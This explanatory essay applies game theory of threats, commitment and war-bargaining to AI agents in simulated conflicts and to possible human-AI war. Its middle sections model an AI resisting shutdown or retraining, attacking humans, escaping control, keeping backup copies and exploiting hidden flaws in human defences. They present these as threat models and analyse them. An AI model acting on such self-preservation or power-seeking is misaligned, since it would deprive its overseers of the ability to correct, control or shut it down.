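# How AI agents respond to human threats and coercion in simulated conflict

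## The basic ideas of threats, deterrence and simulated conflict

Researchers now put AI systems into games, wargames and simulated crises in which another side threatens them, and record whether the systems give in, hold out or strike back. The interest is partly practical, since defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI might support human judgment in a crisis, as Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence*. Most of the ideas used to interpret the results come from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who in the 1950s and 1960s treated conflict as a kind of bargaining, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

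In a threat, one side says it will harm the other unless the other does, or refrains from doing, something. For example, a union may tell an employer that it will strike unless wages rise. In a promise, one side says it will do, or refrain from doing, something for the other's benefit. For example, a captive may swear not to inform on the kidnapper in return for release. Promises can be as hard to believe as threats. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the kidnapper and captive may both want this promise to be binding but have no way to make it so.

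Coercion means using threats or limited harm to influence what another party does. It includes deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to stop the other side from acting, as when a government lays a minefield along its border so that nobody will cross. Compellence, Schelling's term, aims to make the other side act or give something up, as when a navy blockades an island until the missiles there are removed.

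A commitment is a step that binds a party to carry out a threat or promise. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take his offer or leave it. The credibility of a threat or promise is how likely the other side thinks it is to be carried out. In the 1960s, some Frenchmen doubted that American troops would defend France, though nobody seemed to doubt that they would defend California.

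### A small threat game

Suppose that a threatener demands something worth 4 to each side, and says that it will punish the target for refusing.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | 4 | −4 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries it out | −2 | −10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener does not carry it out | 0 | 0 |

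Both sides know these numbers and play the game only once. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working towards the first. If the target refuses, the threatener makes the last decision. It would lose 2 by punishing and nothing by letting the matter drop, so it lets the matter drop. The target can work this out beforehand, so it expects to lose 4 by complying and nothing by refusing, and it refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so it has nothing to gain from making the threat. The threat is empty even though the target would lose two and a half times as much from the punishment as from complying.

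If the threatener visibly commits itself, before the target chooses, to punishing refusal, the target's payoff is −10 if it refuses and −4 if it complies. The target therefore complies, and the threatener gains 4 without having to punish. The threatener benefits from giving up the option to let the matter drop, which is the central paradox of Schelling's 1956 essay.

A commitment can work without being absolutely binding. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treats commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to its own backing down. In the game above, any penalty larger than 2 makes the threat credible, because the threatener then does better by punishing than by backing down. With a penalty of 1, the threatener would still rather back down, and the target knows it.

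The target does not have to be certain of punishment to comply. If it puts the chance of being punished for refusing at *p*, it loses 10*p* on average by refusing, so a target that minimises its average loss complies when 10*p* > 4, or *p* > 0.4. But the target also has to believe that complying will spare it. Let *q* be the chance that it is punished even if it complies. It then loses 4 + 10*q* on average by complying, and the condition becomes *p* − *q* > 0.4. A target that is sure to be punished for refusing will still refuse if it has a 70 per cent chance of being punished after complying. Schelling made the same point when he said that a threat has to leave the other side a choice.

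Binding oneself to a threat is also risky, because if the target still refuses, the threatener must carry out the punishment and loses 2. With these payoffs, the risk is worthwhile only when the chance of compliance is above one third, so a target with a known policy of refusing threats may never receive one. A target that cannot receive messages is similarly protected, provided the threatener knows this before committing.

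A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. If punishing left the threatener with −20 instead of −2, a threatener bound to punish would still get compliance, because the target compares only its own payoffs, −4 and −10. (The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me", and Schelling argued against them.) If punishing left the threatener with +1, it would need no commitment, because it would want to punish anyway. Schelling calls this a warning rather than a threat, although people ordinarily call both threats. An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent recognizes an empty threat therefore has to tell the agent both sides' payoffs.

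Nobody in the game can compromise by offering 2 instead of 4, so the game has no bargaining range (the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting).

### Why compellence is usually held to be harder

The game so far is one of compellence, because the target has to hand something over. The same payoffs also fit deterrence. In that version, the target plans to seize something worth 4 to each side, and both sides' payoffs are zero if it does so unpunished. If the target holds back, the threatener is 4 better off and the target 4 worse off, and the other payoffs stay the same. So the payoffs alone give no reason why compelling should be harder than deterring. Schelling's reasons for the difference, given in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, all concern factors that the table omits.

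Deterring an opponent and compelling one differ in who has to move first. A side that wants to deter can make its own retreat impossible and wait, leaving the opponent to make the move that brings on the clash. A side that wants to compel usually has to start something itself, often because that is the only way to become committed. It must then be able to bear what it has started until the pressure works, which limits how large a threat it can make. A tripwire can be set to cause damage out of all proportion to what it protects, because if it works it never goes off. Threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is much less convincing, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb has been thrown, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

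Compellence also needs a deadline and a stopping point. "Stop where you are" is a complete instruction, but "go back" leaves open how far and by when. Too short a deadline makes compliance impossible, and too long a one makes it unnecessary. Assurance, the *q* of the game, is also harder to give. An opponent that stays on its own side of a line can see day after day that nobody shoots, but one that has to retreat a mile has only the threatener's word that there will be no demand for a second mile.

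Finally, a government that never invades can say that it never meant to, but one that withdraws under bombardment has plainly submitted, and the humiliation adds to its losses. In the game, if humiliation increases what the government loses by complying from 4 to 7, the credibility that the threatener needs rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates most of these ideas. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting weapons in Cuba. The warning failed, and President Kennedy then had to get the Soviet Union to remove missiles that would stay in place if it did nothing. He chose a blockade. Once the ships were in place, the navy could wait, and the Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to decide whether its steamers would seek a collision. Schelling interprets the blockade as a compellent threat that luckily had some of the static qualities of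 a deterrent one. Even so, the Soviet government could not claim afterwards that it had been about to remove the missiles anyway.

These arguments are based on cases, and comparing success rates would be hard because successful deterrence leaves no event to count. Schelling grants that no one can be sure NATO kept the Soviet Union out of Western Europe. The distinction between deterrence and compellence is also blurry. Telling an opponent to stop something it is already doing, such as flying over one's territory, sounds like deterrence but has the timing problems of compellence. A simulation in which the agent's forces are already advancing when the warning arrives is therefore closer to a test of compellence, even if its designer calls it deterrence.

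### Three kinds of agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment. Some agents follow fixed rules written by a programmer. A bargaining program, for example, might accept any offer above 30 per cent and reject everything else. Other agents learn a strategy over a very large number of games, often against copies of themselves, by shifting towards the choices that scored well. A third kind uses a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, which researchers can set up to choose actions. Some agents combine these approaches.

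Threats affect each kind of agent differently. Schelling remarked that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear or understand it. This applies to a fixed-rule agent with no input for messages, which can react only to its opponent's moves. If the opponent can read the program, however, they can see that the agent is committed, because it cannot back down unless the programmer included that option. A learned-play agent reacts to a threatening position to the extent that similar positions led to losses in training, and one that trained only against copies of itself may never have met the kind of bluff that people try. A language model can respond to a threat made in ordinary words without having played the game before. Its response depends on its training and instructions and can vary between runs, so a single reply is weak evidence of how it generally responds.

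Since a language model only reads and writes text, a program has to turn the conflict into text and the model's answers back into moves. Payne did this for a wargame, a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and rules or umpires determine the results. Each model played the leader of one of two rival nuclear powers in a scenario such as a contest over resources with a deadline. It chose from a list of thirty actions, ranging from surrender to thermonuclear launch. The list adapts the strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", where escalation means moving to a more severe form of conflict. The models saw only descriptions in words, so they had to infer which actions were more severe. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal.

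In such a simulation, a model that signals a nuclear strike can still do nothing, so its threat starts out like the unbound threat in the table. Any credibility has to come from what the model does in other turns. Both sides also choose at the same time, so a threatener can respond to a refusal only on the next turn.

### Who makes the threat

In a study, the threat may come from a live person, a script that an experimenter wrote beforehand, or another model. If a person and a script send a language model the same sentence against the same background, the model cannot tell them apart, so its first reply cannot depend on which one sent it. The sources do differ in which threats they make and what they do next.

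Testing an agent against live people is the only way to see how it handles human adversaries as they actually behave. People choose when to make a threat, notice hesitation, change their demands halfway, and sometimes punish out of anger even when it hurts them too, which the payoffs of a simple game do not predict. But such games are slow, and no two threats in them are alike, so when the agent yields, it is hard to tell whether the size, tone or timing of the threat was the reason. Volunteers playing for small stakes may also behave differently from heads of state, and people who know they face a machine may threaten it more readily than they would threaten a person.

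Using a script sacrifices that realism for control. The experimenter can repeat the same threat many times and change one thing. In the threat game, for instance, the experimenter could cut the target's loss from punishment from 10 to 3. Since the target loses 4 by complying, complying is then a mistake even if punishment is certain, and an agent that still complies is reacting to threatening language rather than to the payoffs. A script cannot show how the agent copes with an adversary who adapts, and its threats are only as lifelike as the experimenter's idea of how people threaten.

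Setting models against each other gives each one an opponent that adapts, at low cost. Payne's tournament ran to 21 games and 329 turns, all played between models. The results are good evidence of how those models treat one another's threats, but they apply to human adversaries only if the opposing model threatens and retaliates as people do. Payne argues that such simulations need calibrating against known patterns of human reasoning. Models also learn from overlapping text, and in three of the 21 games a model faced a copy of itself. A tendency that both sides share, such as treating every signal as a bluff, could easily be mistaken for a general feature of threats. These limits are easier to overlook because the scenario described each model's opponent as the leader of a rival state, although another model was choosing that leader's every move.

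## Conflict between humans and machines as failed bargaining

In the threat game, the target could only comply or refuse. Most disputes also allow a compromise, which makes fighting harder to explain. If two sides can both foresee roughly how a war would turn out, they could agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents states from doing so. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humanity and AI.

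### The bargaining range

Suppose a human side and an AI dispute a prize worth 100, such as a stock of computing power, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The human side wins with probability 0.8, and each side loses 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. On average, fighting leaves the human side with 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and the AI with 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. The human side therefore prefers any share above 70 to fighting, and the AI prefers any share above 10, which it gets whenever the human side takes less than 90. Any division that gives the human side between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting.

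More generally, let the prize be 1, let *w* be the human side's chance of winning, and let *h* and *a* be the costs of war to the human side and the AI. Both sides will accept a deal only if the human share is between *w* − *h* and *w* + *a*. With even odds and costs of 0.1 for each side, for example, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width is *h* + *a*, so the costs of fighting create the room for a deal. Changing the odds only moves the range. A weak side can expect a small share, but weakness alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

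This undermines a common explanation of war, that states fight when each expects to gain more than it loses. In the example, the human side expects to win 80 and the AI expects to win 20, and each expects to lose 10 by fighting. Both expect a net gain from war, but both would do better by settling.

Fearon's result needs only a few assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about what it is. Neither side may prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half of it. And the prize must be divisible. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. For example, the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince should have the Spanish throne. In principle the two candidates could have alternated, although custom made this unthinkable.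 Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the issue is indivisible.

### Misjudging the other side

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational sides might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength or determination and a motive to misrepresent it.

Suppose the AI has discovered a weakness in the human side's defences and puts its own chance of winning at 0.5. The human side does not know about the weakness and still puts its chance at 0.8. The AI now expects 40 from war and the human side expects 70, so satisfying both would take 110 when there is only 100 to divide. With these costs of war, the range of acceptable settlements disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2. A smaller disagreement only narrows the range. If the AI put its chance at 0.35, both sides could still accept a settlement in which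 the human side kept between 70 and 75.

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose they do, but the human side does not know how much a war would cost the AI. It thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the cost is 10 and a 25 per cent chance that it is only 2, as it might be if the AI has copies of itself stored elsewhere. The human side makes one offer, and the AI either accepts it or fights. An AI with a cost of 10 would let the human side keep 90, but an AI with a cost of 2 expects 18 from war, so it would let the human side keep only 82.

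If the human side claims 82, it is sure to get 82. If it claims 90, it gets 90 three times out of four and otherwise ends up in a war worth 70, which averages 85. Claiming 90 is the better choice, and it leads to war one time in four. The human side has not reasoned badly here. It took a gamble that pays on average and happened to face a tougher opponent than it expected. (Whether people really gamble in this way is something that researchers can check by having them play war-bargaining games against a program.)

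Asking the AI what a war would cost it would not tell the human side which kind of AI it faces. An AI with a cost of 10 would get 18 instead of 10 if the human side believed that its cost was 2, so both kinds would give the same answer. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements cost nothing and the side making the demand does not choose it at random, that side makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. In July 1914, the German government received several warnings that Russia would fight for Serbia. It gave them little weight, since a bluffing Russia would have issued them too, and the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, but such steps themselves create a risk of war.

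A side can also lose an advantage by revealing it to prove its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own army. But it could not convince Russia by explaining how it planned to win, because Russia could then have prepared for the plan. An AI that had found a flaw in a computer network would be in a similar position, since the network's owners could repair the flaw as soon as they learned of it.

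### Promises that will not hold

Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a bargain exists that both sides prefer to war, but at least one side would have a reason to break it later. This problem can lead to war even when the two sides know everything about each other.

In a two-period version of the example, each period has a prize of 100. A war in the first period settles both prizes, so the winner takes 200. The human side's chance of winning is 0.8 in the first period but falls to 0.2 in the second because the AI is improving.

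| | Human side | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 | 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 |
| Peace, on the best terms the human side can expect | 100 + 30 = 130 | 0 + 70 = 70 |
| A division that both prefer to war | 160 | 40 |

The AI can offer at most the whole prize of 100 in the first period. In the second period, it would expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it would never accept less than 70, and the human side could get at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to the human side and war is worth 150, so the human side attacks.

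Both sides would be better off with the division in the last row. But even if the human side took the whole first prize, it would need 60 of the second, which would leave the AI with 40. By then the AI could get 70 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep a promise to accept 40. If something bound the AI to that promise, the human side would have no reason to attack. Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, not because it fears a later attack.

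Whether the human side does better by attacking depends on the size of the shift. If its chance fell only to 0.5, the AI would accept anything above 40 in the second period. Peace could then be worth as much as 160 to the human side, more than it would expect from attacking. In this example, attacking is the better choice only if the human side's chance would fall below 0.4. Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. The rising side can also have a reason to limit its own growth. The AI expects only 30 from a war in the first period, so it would gain by keeping the human side's chance above 0.4, if it could do so in a way that the human side trusted.

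A large advantage from striking first can cause the same trouble within a single period. In the earlier example with a prize of 100, the human side might win with probability 0.8 if both attack at once, 0.95 if it strikes first and 0.65 if the AI does. The human side would then need 85 to refrain from attacking and the AI would need 25. Together that is 110, so no division of the prize keeps both peaceful. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

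### Goldstein's application to AI

Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. By war, he means any large-scale, sustained and violent conflict fought to achieve some goal. The AI side might be one system, a swarm of copies or an organization of different systems, and it does not need a government. He expresses the cost of war as the fraction *d* of the prize that fighting destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and the human side wins with probability 0.8, the human share has to lie between 64 and 84. (Goldstein misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), where *p* is the first side's chance of winning. That is the smallest share that the second side would accept, not the largest that the first could keep.)

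His argument begins with the difficulty of estimating who would win. Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be over access to information or control of parts of the internet, where there is little experience to draw on. Weapons that work against people, such as germs and gas, may do nothing to software. There have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Engineers do not write an AI's strategies by hand, so they have little insight into how it would pursue its goals, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising elsewhere. AI systems may also make decisions far faster than people can, which would affect the odds in ways that are hard to predict.

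Despite these difficulties, two sides that are very unsure can still make a deal if they arrive at the same estimate, so Goldstein adds reasons why their estimates would differ. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence in different ways. Many people may also struggle to see an AI as anything but an obedient tool, so they may treat a human victory as certain. In the example, a human side that put its chance at 1 would insist on at least 90, and an AI that put its own chance above 0.2 would refuse. Both sides also have the usual motive to bluff, and bluffing works better when nobody has a good idea of the truth.

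By Fearon's standards, only the bluffing belongs in a theory of rational war. He follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one is reasoning imperfectly. Goldstein says he assumes largely rational behaviour, but some of his causes depend on flaws in human or machine reasoning. Those causes may be no less important, since Fearon himself suspects that limited reasoning explains more disagreements about military strength than secret information does.

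A more serious gap is that misjudgements lead to war only if the two sides' combined estimates of winning are too optimistic. If the human side put its chance of winning at 0.6 and the AI put its own at 0.1, both would accept any human share from 50 to 100, and a deal would be easier than before. Goldstein gives a reason to expect overconfidence in humans, but not in AIs. Poor measurement therefore makes the outcome harder to predict, but does not necessarily make war more likely.

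Goldstein's argument about promises depends on the AI side growing stronger. He cites 2020 research on scaling laws, which found that language models become more accurate by a predictable amount each time developers multiply the data or computing power used in training. He also cites 2022 research on emergent capabilities, which found that models sometimes went abruptly from failing a kind of task to managing it. Finally, he considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. In all three cases, the human side could expect its chance of winning to fall, as in the two-period example, and would have little reason to trust a bargain struck today.

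The scaling laws are the weakest part of this argument. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon showing that rational sides can often reach a bargain during a gradual shift of power, and they could plan for steady, predictable improvement. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, but the evidence for them comes from benchmarks, and Goldstein has already argued that benchmark scores are a poor guide to the chance of winning a war. Progress in AI may also strengthen the human side if people keep control of some advanced AI systems.

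Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power between humans and AIs. Goldstein's examples are a right for AIs to improve themselves and an off-switch under human control. Any compromise that allows limited self-improvement makes the AI somewhat stronger in the next round of bargaining, while accepting an off-switch makes it weaker. He compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, high ground that would give either side a lasting military advantage.

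Goldstein also asks whether a war between humans and AIs, once begun, would stay limited. He uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations around conspicuous dividing lines, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein thinks many of these lines would be missing in a war with AIs. AIs may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return for the AIs sparing theirs, and AI data centres may stand inside human cities.

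He proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, wargames, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and AI systems that are more like humans in how they reason and what they have to lose. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. In the two-period example, a limit on capability growth would prevent the war if it kept the human side's chance above 0.4.

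### Legal rights and the payoffs of peace

Goldstein also proposes encouraging trade between humans and AIs, an idea he develops with the law professor Peter Salib. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, which treats an AI as the property of the company that built it. A company does better with a system that shares 80 per cent of its goals than with one that shares 40 per cent, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain even a partly misaligned AI. The AI cannot achieve its goals after a shutdown, so it has a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company.

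Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which each side can either attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. Each cell lists the human side's payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
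| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and so does the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It depends on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact figures, and that order follows from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used, attacks destroy some of what is at stake, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one.

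Neither side can make an offer in this game, so it describes a situation in which bargaining has already failed. The advantage of attacking plays the same role as the first-strike advantage in Fearon's model. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often makes attacking the best choice whatever the other side does. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of striking first, but he finds no sign that they thought this made war unavoidable, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. AI may be different, because software companies routinely replace unsatisfactory systems. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, and they use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to resolve.

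They argue that threatening an AI with punishment for bad behaviour would not help. The AI already expects humans to shut it down if they can, so it has nothing more to lose. Like the target in the threat game that expects punishment even after complying, it has no reason to comply. A right not to be shut down would also do little. Humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. The right would benefit the AI only by making humans correspondingly worse off, so whether it brought peace would depend heavily on the starting payoffs.

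Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. But people could offer an AI computing power in return for, say, a cure for a deadly cancer, and courts could enforce many small agreements of this kind. Each agreement would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all of them.

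With the payoffs in the table, peace would be worth more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack only if trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from mutual peace. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better by attacking, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade on this scale would therefore make peace stable once both sides expected it, but would not guarantee that they came to expect it.

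Trade can also offset a shift of power. In the two-period example, suppose the two sides could trade in the second period only if they had not gone to war. If the human side could keep all the gains from trade, trade worth more than 20 would make peace better than attacking. If the sides instead shared equally everything they gained by not fighting in the second period, trade would have to be worth more than 60.

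But paying an AI in computing power could make it stronger, and so cause the shift in power that gives humans a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein recognize the danger that AIs would use contracts to gain power, but they argue that the incentives for peace are strong enough to make the rights beneficial on balance. They add that an AI with property would have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter it.

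### Much stronger AIs and changing goals

Fearon's model does not require the two sides to be equally strong. Suppose that the human side has only a 1 per cent chance of winning and that war would still cost each side 10. The human side would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so it would accept any share at all, and the AI would let it keep up to 11, which leaves a bargaining range. But an AI that much stronger would probably lose little in a war. If its cost fell to 0.1, the human side could keep at most 1.1, and the AI might offer nothing. The two sides could still settle, but for the human side the settlement would hardly differ from defeat.

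The obvious objection to Goldstein's approach is that a far stronger AI would have no reason to bargain. He accepts this for extreme cases, which he compares to people stepping on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein likewise limit their argument to a wide middle range, in which an AI has some chance of escaping human control but trying would be risky. They place today's AI systems below that range because people can still turn them off.

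They reply that the middle range may last longer than people expect because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI could do research worth 1,000 or carry out ten repairs, while a person could do research worth 1 or carry out one repair. The AI is better at both, but each repair takes time it could have used for research worth 100, so it gains by paying a person anything less than 100 to do the repair instead. Humans could therefore have something to sell even to an AI that surpassed them at every task.

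The example works only if the AI's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for less than it would pay people, it would have no reason to hire them. Even if trade were profitable, the AI might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use, and comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that very powerful systems may need nothing from humans, so their reply may only postpone the problem.

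The model also assumes that each side acts as a single agent with settled preferences. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies of an AI with identical goals could act as one decision-maker. The assumption may fit humans less well because, by their account, the company that shuts an AI down gets the benefit, while everyone whom the AI might treat as an enemy shares the risk. A company might therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would have avoided.

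The AI's goal also matters. If anything less than the entire prize were worthless to it, it might prefer even a 20 per cent chance of victory to any compromise. Fearon's model excludes agents that would gamble in this way.

Unstable goals need not prevent an immediate deal. If an AI's willingness to fight varied from one run to the next, the human side could still choose a sensible offer, as it could with any opponent whose willingness to fight it did not know. Lasting agreements are harder, because the AI's goals may have changed by the time it has to keep its promise. The human side could also change those goals deliberately by retraining the AI. An AI that foresaw this would have as little reason to trust a human promise as the human side had to trust the AI's in the two-period example.

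## Commitment and the refusal to give in to threats

In Fearon's model, two sides may fight because neither can bind itself to keep a peaceful bargain. But a side that can bind itself may use this to take a larger share. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a buyer and a seller there know each other's limits, the first to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible prices and prevents a sale.

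### Ways of binding oneself

Real commitments are rarely so firm. The house buyer's bet may fail if the seller can reach the third party, who collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000 and so might release the buyer for a small payment. Other devices leave the bargainer unable to concede. Union officials may stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials could not settle for less even if they wanted to. A principal can also send an agent with instructions that are hard to change, and let the other side see them. A company can do the same with a bargaining program, provided the other side believes the company will not edit the program partway through.

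In a 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the strategist Daniel Ellsberg described four ways to make a threat believable when it would hurt the threatener to carry it out. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

An opponent can sometimes argue a committed party out of its position. Schelling advised giving the other side an excuse to move by showing it that a moderate concession would be consistent with its original principles. This kind of argument can also work on a language model that has only stated a commitment, since even a model that has learned to write like Schelling is not bound by what it writes.

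### Chicken and the risk of disaster

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). Each cell lists the first driver's payoff first.

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
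| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6, so they crash one time in 36.

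If one driver visibly commits to daring, the other swerves, because they get 1 by swerving and −9 by daring. Schelling suggested, half-seriously, that the right of way might go to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured, since that driver would have no reason to avoid an accident.

A commitment to certain disaster is hard to believe when the disaster would also hurt the threatener. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". He illustrated it with two quarrelling climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, a scene that History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells. Neither climber can credibly threaten to jump. But one can dance closer and closer to the edge, and then only has to convince the other that they will accept a higher risk of slipping, as another History News Network article explains.

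In the threat game, the target loses 4 if it complies and 10 if it is punished, so it refuses when the risk of punishment is below 0.4. Suppose the threatener starts a process that will punish a refusal half the time. The target would now lose 5 on average by refusing, so it complies. If the threatener has misjudged the target and it refuses anyway, the threatener loses 1 on average, rather than the 2 it would lose if punishment were certain. The process has to be outside the threatener's control, because otherwise the threatener would stop it as soon as the target refused.

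The risk can also build gradually until one side gives way. A threatener that expects to win after running a total risk of *r* gets 4(1 − *r*) − 2*r* on average, which beats giving up as long as *r* is below two thirds. The target would accept a total risk of at most 0.4 to outlast the threatener. If both sides know these limits, the target should give in at the start. But if disaster cost the threatener 10 as well, the threatener's limit would fall to about 0.29, and the target could outlast it.

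### A policy of never giving in

A target can also commit to refusing all threats. If a share *s* of targets in the threat game always refuses, a bound threatener that cannot tell which ones will refuse gets 4(1 − *s*) − 2*s* on average, so it gains from threatening only if *s* is below two thirds. It gains an average of 1 per threat if half of the targets refuse and loses 0.5 if three quarters do.

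Below this threshold, refusers lose 10 from each threat, while compliers lose only 4. Above it, the threats stop, and compliers benefit as much as refusers do. Each target therefore has a reason to comply and let others refuse.

This changes if the threatener can learn a particular target's policy before binding itself. Suppose it recognizes a refuser with probability *v* and threatens everyone it has not recognized as one. A refuser then loses 10(1 − *v*) on average and a complier loses 4, so refusing is better when *v* is above 0.6.

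A policy of refusing threats does not have to be absolute. If a target is known to refuse 70 per cent of the time, at random, the threatener would lose 0.2 on average by threatening it. If a threat comes anyway, this target loses 8.2 on average, instead of the 10 it would lose by always refusing.

### The argument from decision theory

An agent that considers only the effects of its present action gives in once it has received a binding threat. Supporters of two less conventional theories of rational choice argue that it should refuse. In updateless decision theory, as Baumann explains in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent looks for the best policy, a plan that assigns an action to every possible input, instead of choosing the best option at each moment. In functional decision theory, which is closely related, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure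 that others may be able to predict, and chooses the output that would have the best results, including its effects on those who predict it.

Suppose the threatener can predict the target perfectly. It will then make the threat only if the target's procedure leads it to comply, so a target that would comply loses 4 and one that would refuse loses nothing. The target should therefore have a procedure that refuses. It should also stick to this if a threat does arrive, because a tendency to change its mind at that point would make threats worthwhile. With these payoffs, refusing is still better when prediction is imperfect, as long as the threatener recognizes a refuser more than 60 per cent of the time.

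The argument assumes that the threatener adapts to the target's policy. But the threatener could reason the same way and adopt a policy of threatening every target and punishing every refusal. A target that foresaw this would do better to comply. Each side wants the other to adapt, just as each driver in a game of chicken wants the other to swerve, and neither theory clearly settles which side should. Baumann also points out that a firm commitment against giving in makes threateners worse off, so they may punish it to discourage others from making the same commitment. He does not consider this decisive, and thinks such commitments might still be valuable.

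A threatener may also not know about an agent's policy of never giving in. The agent's own claim to have this policy is weak evidence, because an agent that does give in could claim the same. A reputation is more convincing. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen, because the company has to think of its reputation in later accidents. An AI agent whose conversations are private and separate cannot build such a reputation.

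Even an agent with a firm policy has to decide what counts as a threat. Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an online discussion, one participant gives the example of a spouse who asks to be paid for staying faithful, which seems acceptable if the spouse would otherwise really get a divorce. The participant also argues that selling food to a family becomes extortion once the family is so poor that the seller ought to give it away. On this view, whether something is extortion depends on what people ought to do, which the two sides may well dispute.

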